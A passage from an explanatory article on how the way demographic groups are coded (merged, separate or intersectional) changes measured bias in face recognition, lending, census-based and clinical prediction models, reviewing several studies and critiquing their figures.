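| Darker men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

An auditor who looked only at sex, or only at skin type, would have found a large bias in all three programs, so none of them is a checkerboard. Crossing the axes slightly more than doubles the violation, from 1.05 to 2.30 for Microsoft, from 1.13 to 2.45 for Face++ and from 0.85 to 1.87 for IBM.

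Crossing sex with skin type also shows that the errors were concentrated among darker women, who made up 21.3% of the sample but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the mistakes. Face++'s 16.5% error rate for darker people combines two very different rates, 34.5% for darker women and 0.7% for darker men, its lowest for any group. If the effects of sex and skin type simply added up, the error rate for darker women would have been 5.9% (6.0% for lighter women, plus 0.7% for darker men, minus 0.8% for lighter men).

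The African photographs tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which could have caused part of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the comparison within South Africa, where the parliament's photographs were of good quality and its members had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker women there and made no mistakes in the other three groups.

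These programs are now out of date, but newer tests of face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person, show a similar pattern. According to ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms in 2019 and found that African American women were more likely than other groups to be falsely matched when the software searched a database.

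UK police search custody photographs in the Police National Database with a program called Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the version in use, 5.5, with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The program gives each possible match a similarity score, and the user can set a threshold below which it returns nothing. To measure false positives, the laboratory searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often a photograph still scored above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, this happened in the following share of searches:

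| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 3.0% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Black | 9.9% | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| White | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.04% |
| Everybody | 3.8% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Each axis again reveals a bias, but together the axes are misleading about black men. Black men belong to the ethnic group with the highest false positive rate, yet their own rate is well below average, because almost all the false positives in searches for black people came from photographs of women. The violation is 1.04 on the ethnicity axis and 2.67 for the combined groups. The test included only 60 black women, and the standard error of their rate is 2.6 points, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. The difference between their rate and that of black men is still too large to be chance (p < 0.001).

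The news article *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) lists the axes separately, describing a system biased against women, young people and ethnic minorities. This is correct for each axis, but readers could easily conclude that black men had an above-average false positive rate. Their rate was below average at every threshold that produced false positives, although it was higher than the rate for white men at most of them.

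Black men did worst on a different measure, the share of people in the database whom the program found. At a threshold of 0.9, the program produced no false positives but missed more of these people. It found 83.0% of black men, 90.1% of black women and 91.9% of people overall. The difference between black men and black women was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). A police force that raised the threshold to protect black women from false matches would miss more genuine matches, especially for black men.

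A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, not the unknown person in the search image, so the laboratory also counted the groups of the people returned, using a threshold of 0.7. When the search images were spread evenly over the six groups, black women made up 37% of the top matches, although they appeared in only about a sixth of the photographs in the database. When the laboratory weighted the searches to reflect police arrests, their share was 9%, because fewer searches involved black women and most false matches belong to the same group as the person searched for.

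Biometric Update reports that version 5.5 is several releases old and that, according to the company, later versions have much less bias. But Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarizing a Guardian report, says that in November 2026 police inspectors still found the algorithm more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

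The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from another company, Idemia, for its new face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and found a range of thresholds at which the software made no mistakes. With no errors, every coding gives the same result. At a looser threshold, where the overall false positive rate was 5%, the rate was 9.1% for black women and 3.6% for black men, though the variation among the six groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). The test photographs were generally good, but the images police search with vary in quality, so a threshold that produced no errors in the test may produce some in an investigation.

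### Four kinds of discrimination

Combined groups can differ because two separate biases add up, or because the combination itself has an effect. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, Kanubala and Valera (2025) argue that only the second is intersectional discrimination in the sense used in legal and social theory, and that existing metrics don't distinguish the two.

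Their definitions use three numbers. The effect of sex is women's approval rate minus men's, and the effect of race is black applicants' rate minus white applicants'. The third is the interaction. If P(g, r) is the approval rate for sex g (1 for women) and race r (1 for black applicants), then

interaction = P(1,1) − P(1,0) − P(0,1) + P(0,0)

The interaction is the sex gap among black applicants minus the sex gap among white applicants. If the sex gap is the same number of percentage points in both races, the interaction is 0. In the checkerboard, it is (40 − 60) − (60 − 40) = −40 points.

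Discrimination is *single-axis* if only one attribute has an effect and there is no interaction. It is *multiple* if both attributes have effects but there is no interaction, *intersectional* if there is only an interaction, and *compounded* if both attributes have effects and there is also an interaction. The invented banks below illustrate these definitions. Each has four groups of equal size and an overall approval rate of 50%.

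| Kind | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Sex effect | Race effect | Interaction | Parallel violation | Intersectional violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-axis | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Multiple | 70% | 50% | 50% | 30% | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Intersectional | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 | 0 | −40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Compounded | 60% | 60% | 60% | 20% | −20 | −20 | −40 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

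The compounded bank treats everybody the same except black women, which many people would consider the clearest case of intersectional discrimination. Black women's low rate also pulls down the averages for women and for black applicants, so the effects of sex and race are not zero. Under these definitions, discrimination is purely intersectional only if some other group gains what black women lose.

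Real cases rarely fit such a strict definition. Kanubala and Valera's example is a hiring study by Weichselbaumer (2020), in which employers invited women with Turkish names to fewer interviews than women with German names, and invited Turkish women who wore a headscarf to fewer still. Since a Turkish name was a disadvantage even without a headscarf, this looks more like compounded discrimination. The errors in *Gender Shades* and in the Cognitec test are also compounded, because both axes show gaps and the interaction between them is large.

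### The experiment with simulated loans

To test the metrics, Kanubala and Valera simulated 10,000 loan applicants for each of five cases: the four kinds of discrimination and a case with no bias. They assigned sex and race at random, independently and with even odds. Education, income, savings, loan size and loan duration then determined who got credit. They added bias through three coefficients, one each for being a woman, being black, and being both.

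The researchers applied four metrics to the simulated decisions. *Demographic disparity* is 1 minus the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest. *Slift* is the ratio between two groups' rates, and *elift* is the ratio between a group's rate and the overall rate. *Subgroup unfairness* is the size-weighted distance defined by Kearns and colleagues. All four metrics were close to zero when there was no bias. They were higher for the single-axis data, and increased further for the intersectional, multiple and compounded data, in that order. Every metric also rose when the researchers strengthened only the interaction, or only the separate effects.

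They also trained a classifier on each dataset and computed eight metrics on its decisions. Most scores for the multiple and compounded cases were higher than in the original data, so the classifier amplified the bias. Some metrics indicated discrimination even in the unbiased case.

Kanubala and Valera conclude that the metrics conflate additive and non-additive bias, and that they are more sensitive to the additive kind. The first conclusion is clearly right, because the formulas use only the sizes of the rates and ignore which group has which rate. For example, the multiple bank in the table has rates of 70%, 50%, 50% and 30%, and a stronger checkerboard would have rates of 30%, 70%, 70% and 30%. All four metrics give these two cases identical scores, because both have equally sized groups and the same highest, lowest and overall rates.

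But the same example casts doubt on the second conclusion. The researchers did not match the amounts of each kind of bias they put into the data, and those amounts affect which kind scores higher. The direct coefficients for a black woman total 2.00 in the single-axis and intersectional data, 1.75 in the multiple data and 3.08 in the compounded data, and sex and race can also affect the decision through education and income. The researchers also rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 across the five datasets, which preserves the order of the scores but not their size.

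The intersectional dataset doesn't quite meet its own definition either. Its coefficient applies only to applicants who are both black and female, so it shifts one cell and leaves the other three unchanged, as in the compounded bank above. Sex and race therefore each still have a separate effect. Testing the definition properly would require a checkerboard pattern, in which adjacent cells shift in opposite directions so that the separate effects cancel out.

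### Should a metric separate the two?

It hardly matters to a black woman who is refused a loan whether she faced two biases added together or a separate bias against black women. The intersectional violation suits an audit meant to find the worst-treated group because it depends on how far that group's rate is from the overall rate, whatever the cause. Replacing it with a measure of interaction would be a mistake. For example, the multiple bank in the table has an interaction of 0 but approves 70% of white men and only 30% of black women.

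The distinction matters more when someone has to fix the problem. In the multiple bank, raising women's rates by 20 points and black applicants' rates by 20 points would bring all four groups to 70%. No such pair of adjustments can fix a checkerboard, because correcting each axis separately leaves the interaction unchanged. If women gain *a* points and black applicants gain *b*, the interaction changes by (a + b) − a − b = 0, so the four rates can never become equal. The distinction can also matter in court, since Kanubala and Valera note that EU and US law often does not explicitly provide for claims that cannot be split into separate grounds.

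Proposed causal methods would trace a disparity to each attribute and to their interaction, but the result depends on the scale. Suppose a bank approves 80% of white men, 40% of white women, 40% of black men and 20% of black women. In ratios there is no interaction, since being a woman halves the rate in both races. In percentage points the interaction is 20 − 40 − 40 + 80 = +20, so the approval rate for black women is 20 points higher than the sum of the two effects would predict. The same rates therefore count as "multiple" discrimination in ratios and "compounded" discrimination in percentage points. In a checkerboard pattern, women do better than men in one race and worse in the other, so there is an interaction on any scale.

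Interactions are also harder to measure than gaps on one axis. With four equal groups and similar rates, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the sex gap, because each of the four rates comes from a quarter of the people. An auditor therefore needs about four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as the sex gap. If a small audit finds no significant interaction, that is weak evidence that there is none.

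## How much does one model's score change when only the coding changes?

Merging groups cannot raise the fairness violation, but how much the violation falls depends on the data. The earlier sections used invented banks with rates chosen to make the effect easy to see. To measure the effect in practice, researchers have to train a model on real data and score the same predictions under several codings. Defrance and colleagues did this while building their benchmark, and their uncorrected model looked about ten times as biased under the finest coding as under the coarsest. Three other studies changed other choices along with the coding, so they are weaker evidence about the effect of coding.

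### One model under three codings

Defrance and colleagues used ACSPublicCoverage, a US census dataset with 1,138,289 records, to predict whether a person under 65 with a low income has public health insurance, such as Medicaid. The sensitive attributes were sex, age and race. As a baseline for comparing mitigation methods, they trained a neural network with no correction for bias. They trained it five times, each with a different split into training and test data, and the average AUC was 81.2%.

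| Violation | Binary | Parallel | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.046 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.021 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

These figures use the model's scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, so a group's positive rate is its average score. Under binary coding, the larger deviation from the overall average is 4.6%. Under intersectional coding, some combination of sex, age and race has an average score 48% above or below the overall average. If the overall average were 0.30, that group's average would be 0.16 or 0.44.

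An auditor who tolerates deviations of up to 5% would pass this model under binary coding but fail it under parallel and intersectional coding. An auditor who tolerates up to 20% would also pass it on demographic parity under parallel coding, but would still fail it under intersectional coding.

The equal opportunity violation grows tenfold from binary to parallel coding, then grows by less than half when the attributes are combined. The demographic parity violation nearly quadruples at the first step and nearly triples at the second. An auditor who checked sex, age and race separately would therefore find most of the equal opportunity violation but only about a third of the demographic parity violation.

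Some of the demographic parity violation may reflect real differences in who has public insurance. The equal opportunity figures compare only people who have it, and they still rise from 0.021 to 0.31.

Defrance and colleagues describe the increase as consistent, but their paper gives numbers for only one of its five census tasks and leaves the rest to its code repository. A tenfold increase may therefore not be typical.

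### An impossible result for yes-or-no decisions

The researchers also turned the scores into decisions with a cut-off of 0.5, and these decisions were correct for 78.8% of people. The preprint reports demographic parity violations of 0.11 under binary coding, 0.50 under parallel coding and 0.31 under intersectional coding.

Larger violations for decisions than for scores are unsurprising, because scores of 0.45 and 0.55 count almost equally in an average, but the cut-off turns one into a 0 and the other into a 1. But the parallel figure is also higher than the intersectional one, which contradicts the paper's inequality. Averaging over five runs can't explain this, because the inequality holds in every run and therefore also in the average.

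The results for the mitigation methods, in the same table, suggest a mistake other than the obvious one, that the two labels are swapped. For each method, the table gives the best accuracy reached while keeping the violation below a set limit. The researchers ran every method at several strengths, and most methods hardly change the model at their weakest setting. Nearly every method should therefore have an entry once the limit is above the uncorrected model's violation.

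| Coding | Limit on the violation | Methods with an entry, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 0.10 | 2 |
| Parallel | 0.30 | 2 |
| Parallel | 0.50 | 9 |
| Intersectional | 0.50 | 2 |
| Intersectional | 0.75 | 3 |
| Intersectional | 1.00 | 8 |

Under parallel coding, the number of entries jumps between 0.30 and 0.50, which fits the printed violation of 0.50, so that figure is probably right. Under intersectional coding, it jumps between 0.75 and 1.00, which fits neither 0.31 nor 0.50, so the printed intersectional figure is probably wrong. The intersectional violation for equal opportunity is also 0.31, so someone may have copied it into the wrong caption. If the true figure is between 0.75 and 1.00, it is roughly seven to nine times the binary figure, not far from the tenfold increase for scores.

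Pooling the smaller racial categories for the intersectional groups could also violate the inequality, but would not explain why so few methods stayed below an intersectional limit of 0.75.

### Twenty-eight evaluations of each model

An auditor also has to decide whom to test. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) studied this choice together with the coding in *One Model Many Scores*. They used *multiverse analysis*, a method from psychology in which researchers repeat an analysis under every combination of the choices they could plausibly have made.

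They also used ACSPublicCoverage. Nine choices about the design of a model, such as which inputs it receives and how to divide age into bins, gave them 61,440 models. They then evaluated each model in 28 ways by combining three further choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Racial groups | White people against everyone else; all nine census categories separately |
| Groups left out of the training data | Leave them out of the test as well; keep them in the test |
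| People tested | Everyone; the largest region; the region with the highest share of white people; Los Angeles; San Francisco; only people outside the military; only US citizens |

The score was Fairlearn's equalized odds difference, which runs from 0 to 1. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the lowest score was 0 and the highest was 1, so the same predictions could look perfectly fair or as unfair as the score allows, depending on the coding.

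One model with a typical amount of variation was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It did not receive race as an input. Its score was 0.638 when the test included everyone and compared all nine races. Other combinations of the three choices brought the score down to 0.

The grouping of races alone can't explain ranges this extreme. A score of 1 means that one group has a rate of 100% and another a rate of 0%. That would be very unlikely in large groups, but the smallest racial category makes up only 0.01% of the data. If a test includes only one truly positive person from that category, the category's true positive rate must be either 0% or 100%. A score of 0 means that the rates are exactly equal, which almost never happens with two large groups. It is more likely in a small subset, such as a mostly white region with few people of other races to compare.

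Another result suggests that a few people had a large influence. When the researchers compared all nine races on the full test data, how they balanced the split between training and test data explained more of the variation in the score (37.5%) than any other design choice. That choice should have little to do with how a model treats people, but it can affect which members of a very small group end up in the test data.

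By contrast, neither how age was binned nor how categories were encoded as model inputs was among the ten largest influences on the score. This supports distinguishing between coding groups for an audit and encoding inputs for a model.

### The effect of the racial grouping

The 28 evaluations of a model form 14 pairs. In each pair, the auditor tests the same people and leaves out the same groups, changing only how race is coded. One evaluation compares all nine races, and the other compares white people with everyone else. The second merges eight categories into one, so its score can never be higher than the first score. The difference between the two scores is the effect of the coding.

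Simson and colleagues do not give figures for these differences. Their appendix charts the distribution of scores under each option, across all models, and they conclude from it that the grouping can consistently mask unequal treatment of minorities. The chart supports the direction of the effect, which the arithmetic already guarantees, but it doesn't give a figure comparable to the tenfold increase in Defrance and colleagues' benchmark. It would be wrong to quote the study's figure of 94.51% as the effect of binary coding.

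Some models have fewer than 28 distinct evaluations. If a model's training data included every racial group, there is nothing to leave out of the test, so only 14 remain. This applies to 12,288 models, a fifth of the total. Other models were trained on only the two largest racial groups. If the test also includes only these two, "white people against everyone else" and "all groups separately" are the same comparison, so the coding has no effect.

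### Fairness hacking

Simson and colleagues use the term *fairness hacking* for changing how a model is evaluated until it looks fair, without changing the model. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many analyses and reports one that gives a statistically significant result. Meding and Hagendorff had used the same term for trying several fairness metrics and reporting the most favourable one. Simson and colleagues show that a developer can get almost any score on the same metric by changing other parts of the evaluation.

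Of their three choices, the racial grouping is probably the easiest to abuse. A regulator would ask why a company had tested a national system only in the country's whitest region, but comparing white and non-white people is so common that the company wouldn't have to justify it. In Defrance and colleagues' data, a developer could truthfully report a violation of 0.046 under binary coding.

The same result can happen without any intent to deceive. An auditor may use two groups because the software accepts only two, or because an earlier audit did. A reader cannot tell this from a deliberate choice, since in both cases the report gives one low score and omits the others.

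Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the scores from every evaluation instead of selecting one. This takes little work for a finished model, because an auditor only has to save the predictions and recompute the score 28 times. But the list still depends on which evaluations the auditor thought to include, and it shows a test of a few dozen people in one region as prominently as a test of everyone. Reporting the number of people behind each score would help readers judge how seriously to take it.

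### Does the coding change which model looks fairest?

Developers often use fairness scores to choose between models. A finer coding matters more for this choice if it changes which model is fairest than if it raises every model's score by the same proportion. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reports that the order of the models changed almost completely between different uses of one dataset.

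The Bank Marketing dataset records telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell long-term deposits. The task is to predict which customers would sign up. The researchers looked at nine published papers that had used the dataset and found seven different set-ups. The papers used two versions of the data and treated age, job, marital status, or both age and job as the sensitive attribute. Those that used age split it into two groups in three different ways. One split, used in three papers, compares people aged about 25 to 60 with everyone else. This puts 20-year-olds and 70-year-olds in the same group, so a bias against the young and a bias in favour of the old could cancel out.

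The researchers trained 13 models under each set-up and ranked them once by how well they predicted and once by fairness. They averaged the results over ten splits of the data. They compared the rankings from different set-ups using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Ranking by | Average correlation between set-ups |
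|---|---|
| Performance (F1 score) | 0.747 |
| Fairness (equalized odds difference) | 0.04 |

The model that predicted best under one set-up usually predicted well under the others, but picking the fairest model under one set-up was little better than chance for finding a fair one under the others. In one run, the model that ranked second for fairness under one set-up came second to last under another. The researchers also found unstable rankings when they used a different fairness measure to test algorithms that other researchers had designed to be fair.

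This result is not due to coding alone, because the set-ups also differ in which attribute they treat as sensitive. A paper that uses age and one that uses marital status measure different kinds of discrimination, and there is no reason to expect the same model to do best on both. The choice of attribute also changes the models, since the researchers used every column except the sensitive ones as an input. For example, age is an input to the models in the marital-status set-up but not to those in the age set-up.

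Chance probably plays a part too. Within a set-up, the best and worst models differed on average by only 0.10 on the fairness score, compared with 0.20 on the F1 score, so smaller random errors could reorder them. The paper's formula for equalized odds difference also uses only true positive rates, which depend only on the customers who signed up. The rankings were more stable when the researchers used demographic parity, which includes all customers. Simson and colleagues say this is likely because demographic parity uses more data.

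To isolate the effect of coding, one would compare set-ups that use the same version of the data and differ only in where they divide age. It would also help to know how strongly the fairness rankings correlate between different splits of the data within one set-up. If that correlation were also close to 0, the ranking would be mostly noise under any coding.

### From two age groups to ten

The number of groups can grow even faster when a system makes decisions about pairs of people. *Link prediction*, which social networks use to recommend friends, is the task of guessing which members of a network are or should be connected. If the groups are men and women, there are three kinds of pair: two men, two women, and one of each. In general, m groups make m(m + 1)/2 kinds of pair, so ten age groups make 55.

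A common fairness score merges all kinds of pair into two categories, pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups, and compares the average prediction in each. With ten age groups, the first category contains 10 kinds of pair and the second contains 45.

*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, from August 2026, tests a criticism of this score. Suppose 30% of a network's links are between men, 30% are between women and 40% are mixed, but a list of 1,000 recommendations contains 500 pairs of men, 100 pairs of women and 400 mixed pairs. Pairs of women are badly underrepresented, but comparing the combined share of same-sex pairs doesn't show this. The surplus of male pairs offsets the shortage of female pairs, so same-sex pairs make up 60% of both the network's links and the recommendations.

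The alternative is a score called NDKL, which keeps every kind of pair separate. At each position in the ranked list, it compares the mix of pairs recommended so far with the mix in the network, and it gives more weight to positions near the top. It measures the difference between the two mixes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / πⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of pairs of kind j in the list and πⱼ is their share in the network. For the 1,000 recommendations as a whole,

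D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.4) = 0.146

Merging the two same-sex kinds makes the shares 0.6 and 0.4 in both the list and the network, so D = 0. Merging can never raise this divergence, because of the log-sum inequality. NDKL adds up such divergences with positive weights, so merging can't raise it either.

To test more than two groups, the researchers linked each customer in a credit dataset to the ten most similar others. They divided the customers' ages into more and more bins, up to ten, and applied a mitigation method called MORAL. The merged score stayed around 0.0001 for every number of bins, but NDKL rose steadily, as did a second score that keeps the kinds of pair separate. The recommendations remained accurate, with precision and a related measure of ranking quality both between 0.97 and 1.00.

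MORAL trains a separate model for each kind of pair, so the researchers had to retrain it for every coding. With two groups it uses three models, and with ten it uses 55, each of which learns from fewer links. The recommendations therefore change along with the coding, and some of the increase may be a real deterioration rather than bias that the coarser coding hid.

The researchers add that NDKL rose partly because it counts deviations again at every position. The second score, which evaluates the list only once, rose less steeply. The contrast with the flat merged score is also hard to interpret because that score, unlike NDKL, ignores the order of the list. A cleaner comparison would compute NDKL twice on the same list of recommendations, once with all 55 kinds of pair and once with only two.

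### Separating the coding from everything else

The effect of coding is easiest to identify when nothing else about the measurement changes:

| Study | Predictions | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Defrance and colleagues | The same under every coding | The same test records |
| Simson and colleagues, 28 evaluations | The same in every evaluation | Different subsets of people |
| Simson and colleagues, Bank Marketing | New models for every set-up | Two versions of the dataset |
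| *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* | New models for every coding | The same dataset |

Only the first study keeps the model the same and changes only the coding. Moving from binary to parallel coding can mean dividing an attribute into more groups or examining additional attributes. Defrance and colleagues do not say which attribute their binary figures use. If it is sex, the increase from 0.046 to 0.17 comes entirely from adding age and race. If it is race, with white people in one group and everyone else in the other, much of the increase may come from dividing the second group.

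The change from parallel to intersectional coding is easier to interpret because both use all three attributes. The demographic parity violation rises from 0.17 to 0.48. If the researchers pooled small racial categories only for the intersectional coding, the pooling could only have lowered the second figure, and the effect of combining the attributes would be larger than it appears. Chance tends to raise the second figure, because the largest deviation tends to grow as groups get smaller, but a dataset of more than a million records limits this.

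None of the four studies separately reports the effect of splitting "non-white" into its subgroups while everything else stays the same. Simson and colleagues' 14 pairs of evaluations per model would show this effect for each of their 61,440 models, and their code is public. The pairs that test everyone would be the most informative because they include the most people from each racial group.

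## Are the standard racial categories fine enough?

The usual US census categories separate some groups that "non-white" combines, but they still combine others. "White" can include immigrants from Russia and Brazil. "Asian" includes people of both Indian and Chinese descent, although diabetes is nearly twice as common among US patients of Indian descent as among those of Chinese descent.

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used hospital records to compare broad racial categories with finer ones. The performance of medical risk scores usually varied more within the broad categories than between them.

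### Twenty-six groups in one emergency department

The records cover 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients could describe themselves with a broad category, such as "Asian", or a finer one, such as "Asian - Chinese". The researchers sorted them into four broad groups and 26 fine ones. Patients who gave only a broad category form a fine group of their own.

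| Broad group | Patients | Fine groups | Share of visits with only a broad category |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 126,000 | 6 | 92% |
| Black | 32,000 | 4 | 83% |
| Hispanic | 14,000 | 11 | 9% |
| Asian | 11,000 | 5 | 39% |

The scores predict three outcomes: hospital admission (about 45% of visits), a critical outcome (6%), and a return within 72 hours of discharge (3%). A critical outcome is death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours.

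Two of the five scores, NEWS and CART, are established formulas based on age and vital signs. The other three are logistic regressions, one for each outcome, trained on 64 facts about each visit, including the patient's age, chronic conditions and recent hospital stays but not race.

Movva and colleagues measured the false positive rate, the false negative rate, AUC, and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes a model's precision over all possible cut-offs. Three outcomes, four metrics and four broad groups gave 48 combinations. In 34 of them, the trained model's result for at least one fine group differed significantly from the result for its broad group. False positive rates differed in all 12 of their combinations, and AUC in six of 12.

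The researchers then compared the standard deviation of each metric across the four broad groups with its standard deviation across the fine groups inside each broad group, averaged over the four. The variation within broad groups was larger for 9 of the 12 pairs of outcome and metric, and in some cases more than twice as large. This comparison gives every fine group the same weight, so 250 Cuban patients count as much as 4,169 Puerto Rican patients, and it doesn't measure how many people the differences affect.

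### Brazilian patients in the white category

The hospital's records follow census guidelines and count Brazilians as white. It admitted Brazilian patients less often than white patients as a whole. The model missed a larger share of the Brazilian patients who were admitted, and it raised false alarms less often for those who were not. Its AUPRC was significantly lower for Brazilian patients than for white patients overall on all three outcomes.

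An auditor who looks only at the white average would miss this, because Brazilian patients account for just 1,466 of about 244,000 white visits, or 0.6%. If their false negative rate were 20 points higher than everyone else's, the white rate would rise by about a tenth of a point. Their actual weight in the false negative rate is even smaller, because the hospital admitted relatively few of them.

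Movva and colleagues explain the extra false negatives by saying that the model underpredicts Brazilian patients' risk. That may be true, but a high false negative rate doesn't prove it. Suppose a score is exactly right for everybody, puts each patient's risk at either 70% or 30%, and flags those above 50%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 70% risk | 500 | 250 |
| Patients at 30% risk | 500 | 750 |
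| Patients admitted | 500 | 400 |
| False negative rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 225 of 400 (56%) |
| False positive rate | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |

The score misses more than half of group B's admissions even though it doesn't underestimate anyone's risk. Group B has fewer high-risk patients, so a larger share of its admissions comes from people below the cut-off. The Boston results for hospital admission fit this explanation, since no fine-grained group of white patients had a significantly different AUC. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about 117 chest X-ray models. According to its full title, the differences "arise at the shared decision threshold".

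Knowing why the score misses a patient doesn't help that patient, but it affects the remedy. If the model underestimates a group's risk, its developers can correct the estimates. If the estimates are already right, the developers need a different cut-off or better information about each patient.

A calibration check, which compares predicted risks with how often the outcome occurs, can distinguish the two. Movva and colleagues sorted patients into ten bands by predicted risk and averaged the size of the error across the bands. For hospital admission, the error was 2.5% over all patients. In 8 of the 12 combinations of broad group and outcome, at least one fine group's error differed significantly from that of its broad group. But this measure does not show whether predictions are too high or too low, so it cannot confirm that the model underpredicts Brazilian patients' risk.

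### Why the scores work differently

Models often perform worse for groups with few examples in the training data. In Boston, however, the size of a fine-grained group did not correlate with any of the four metrics for hospital admission or critical outcomes. For return visits, it correlated only with the AUPRC and the false positive rate. More data of the same kind would probably have improved the models little, because they reached their best performance with about 30% of the records.

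Outcome rates explained more of the differences between groups. Across the 26 groups, they correlated with the false positive rate, the false negative rate and AUPRC, with rank correlations between 0.56 and 0.88. Korean and Southeast Asian patients, like Brazilians, had both unusual outcome rates and unusual results. Part of this is arithmetic, because a random score has an AUPRC equal to the outcome rate, so a group with a lower admission rate starts from a lower baseline. But outcome rates can't be the whole explanation, because AUC also differed between some groups and did not correlate with outcome rates.

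The groups also arrived with different medical conditions. Compared with other Asian patients, hypothyroidism was 2.9 times as common among Indian patients, and alcohol abuse was 3.5 times as common among Korean patients. Accidental heroin poisoning was 12 times as common among Puerto Rican patients as among other Hispanic patients. Black patients who named a finer group, such as Cape Verdean, had fewer chronic conditions than those who did not. Movva and colleagues suggest that more of the patients who named one may be immigrants, who tend to be healthier than people born in the United States.

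The same condition can imply a different risk in different groups. To test this, the researchers fitted two regressions for each broad group. Both gave every fine group its own baseline risk, but only one also let the weight of each fact about a patient vary between fine groups. This more flexible regression fitted significantly better for hospital admission and critical outcomes in all four broad groups (p < 10⁻⁶).

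Nurses give each patient an urgency rating from 1 to 5 on arrival, and this rating is one of the facts whose weight varies. Its link to death or intensive care differed between fine-grained groups of white, black and Asian patients. If nurses rated everyone consistently, the same rating should imply the same risk. Adjusting each group's baseline would not correct this, because it would move all of a group's scores up or down together. The ranking within the group, and therefore its AUC and AUPRC, would stay the same.

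The tests establish that the groups differ in their medical conditions and in how those conditions are linked to outcomes, but they don't measure how much each difference contributes to the gap in performance.

### Could chance explain the differences?

Small groups have noisy rates, so some would differ from their broad group even if the scores worked equally well for everyone. The 26 groups, three outcomes and four metrics make 312 comparisons, and about 16 of them would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Movva and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With this correction, a difference counts only if chance would produce one at least that large in fewer than about 1 in 6,000 tests.

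The correction is strict, but the p-values for the trained models were probably too low before it was applied. The researchers estimated uncertainty by splitting the data into training and test sets 1,000 times, testing on 70% of the patients each time. Any two test sets share most of their patients, so results vary less between splits than they would between separate samples. By a rough calculation, this makes the confidence intervals about a third too narrow.

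NEWS and CART don't have this problem. They need no training, so the researchers could use bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws a full-sized sample from the data with replacement. At least one fine group still differed significantly in 22 of the 48 cases for NEWS and 32 for CART. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the differences as a whole.

Noise could still affect the comparison of variation within and between broad groups, because it inflates the standard deviation of small groups more than that of large ones. The researchers checked this by shrinking the broad groups to about 15% of their size, so that they had as many patients on average as the fine groups. The variation within broad groups was still larger for the same nine pairs.

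But the average fine group is larger than the typical one, because white patients with no finer label make up a single group of 117,403. The median fine group has about 925 patients, while the smallest broad group has about 1,700 after shrinking. The check therefore removes only part of the extra noise, and a stricter one might reduce the count of nine.

### Patients with no finer label

Most white and black patients gave only a broad category, so the study shows less about differences within these groups than its 26 categories suggest. A Brazilian patient who ticked only "white" is counted among the 117,403 in the broad white category, not among the 820 recorded as Brazilian. Patients may have had no finer identity to report, not found theirs on the form, or not known that they could give one. Movva and colleagues could not tell which of these reasons applied, but they found that the share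 of patients with a finer label did not clearly depend on the year, the type of insurance or how patients arrived.

All the patients also came from one hospital, so results for 500 Korean patients in Boston may not apply to Korean patients in Los Angeles. People could also dispute how the fine groups were assigned to broad ones, since some would count Brazilians as Hispanic.

### Chest X-rays and merged labels

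Research on X-ray models often measures *underdiagnosis*, in which a model marks a sick patient as healthy. The patient may then get no treatment. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured underdiagnosis with broad racial labels in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They found higher rates for black and Hispanic patients, women, patients under 20 and people with Medicaid insurance.

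Bachina and colleagues examined the same error with finer labels in *Coarse Race and Ethnicity Labels Mask Granular Underdiagnosis Disparities* (*Radiology*, 2023). They found that broad labels hide differences in underdiagnosis between the groups they combine. This extends the Boston finding from emergency records to medical images.

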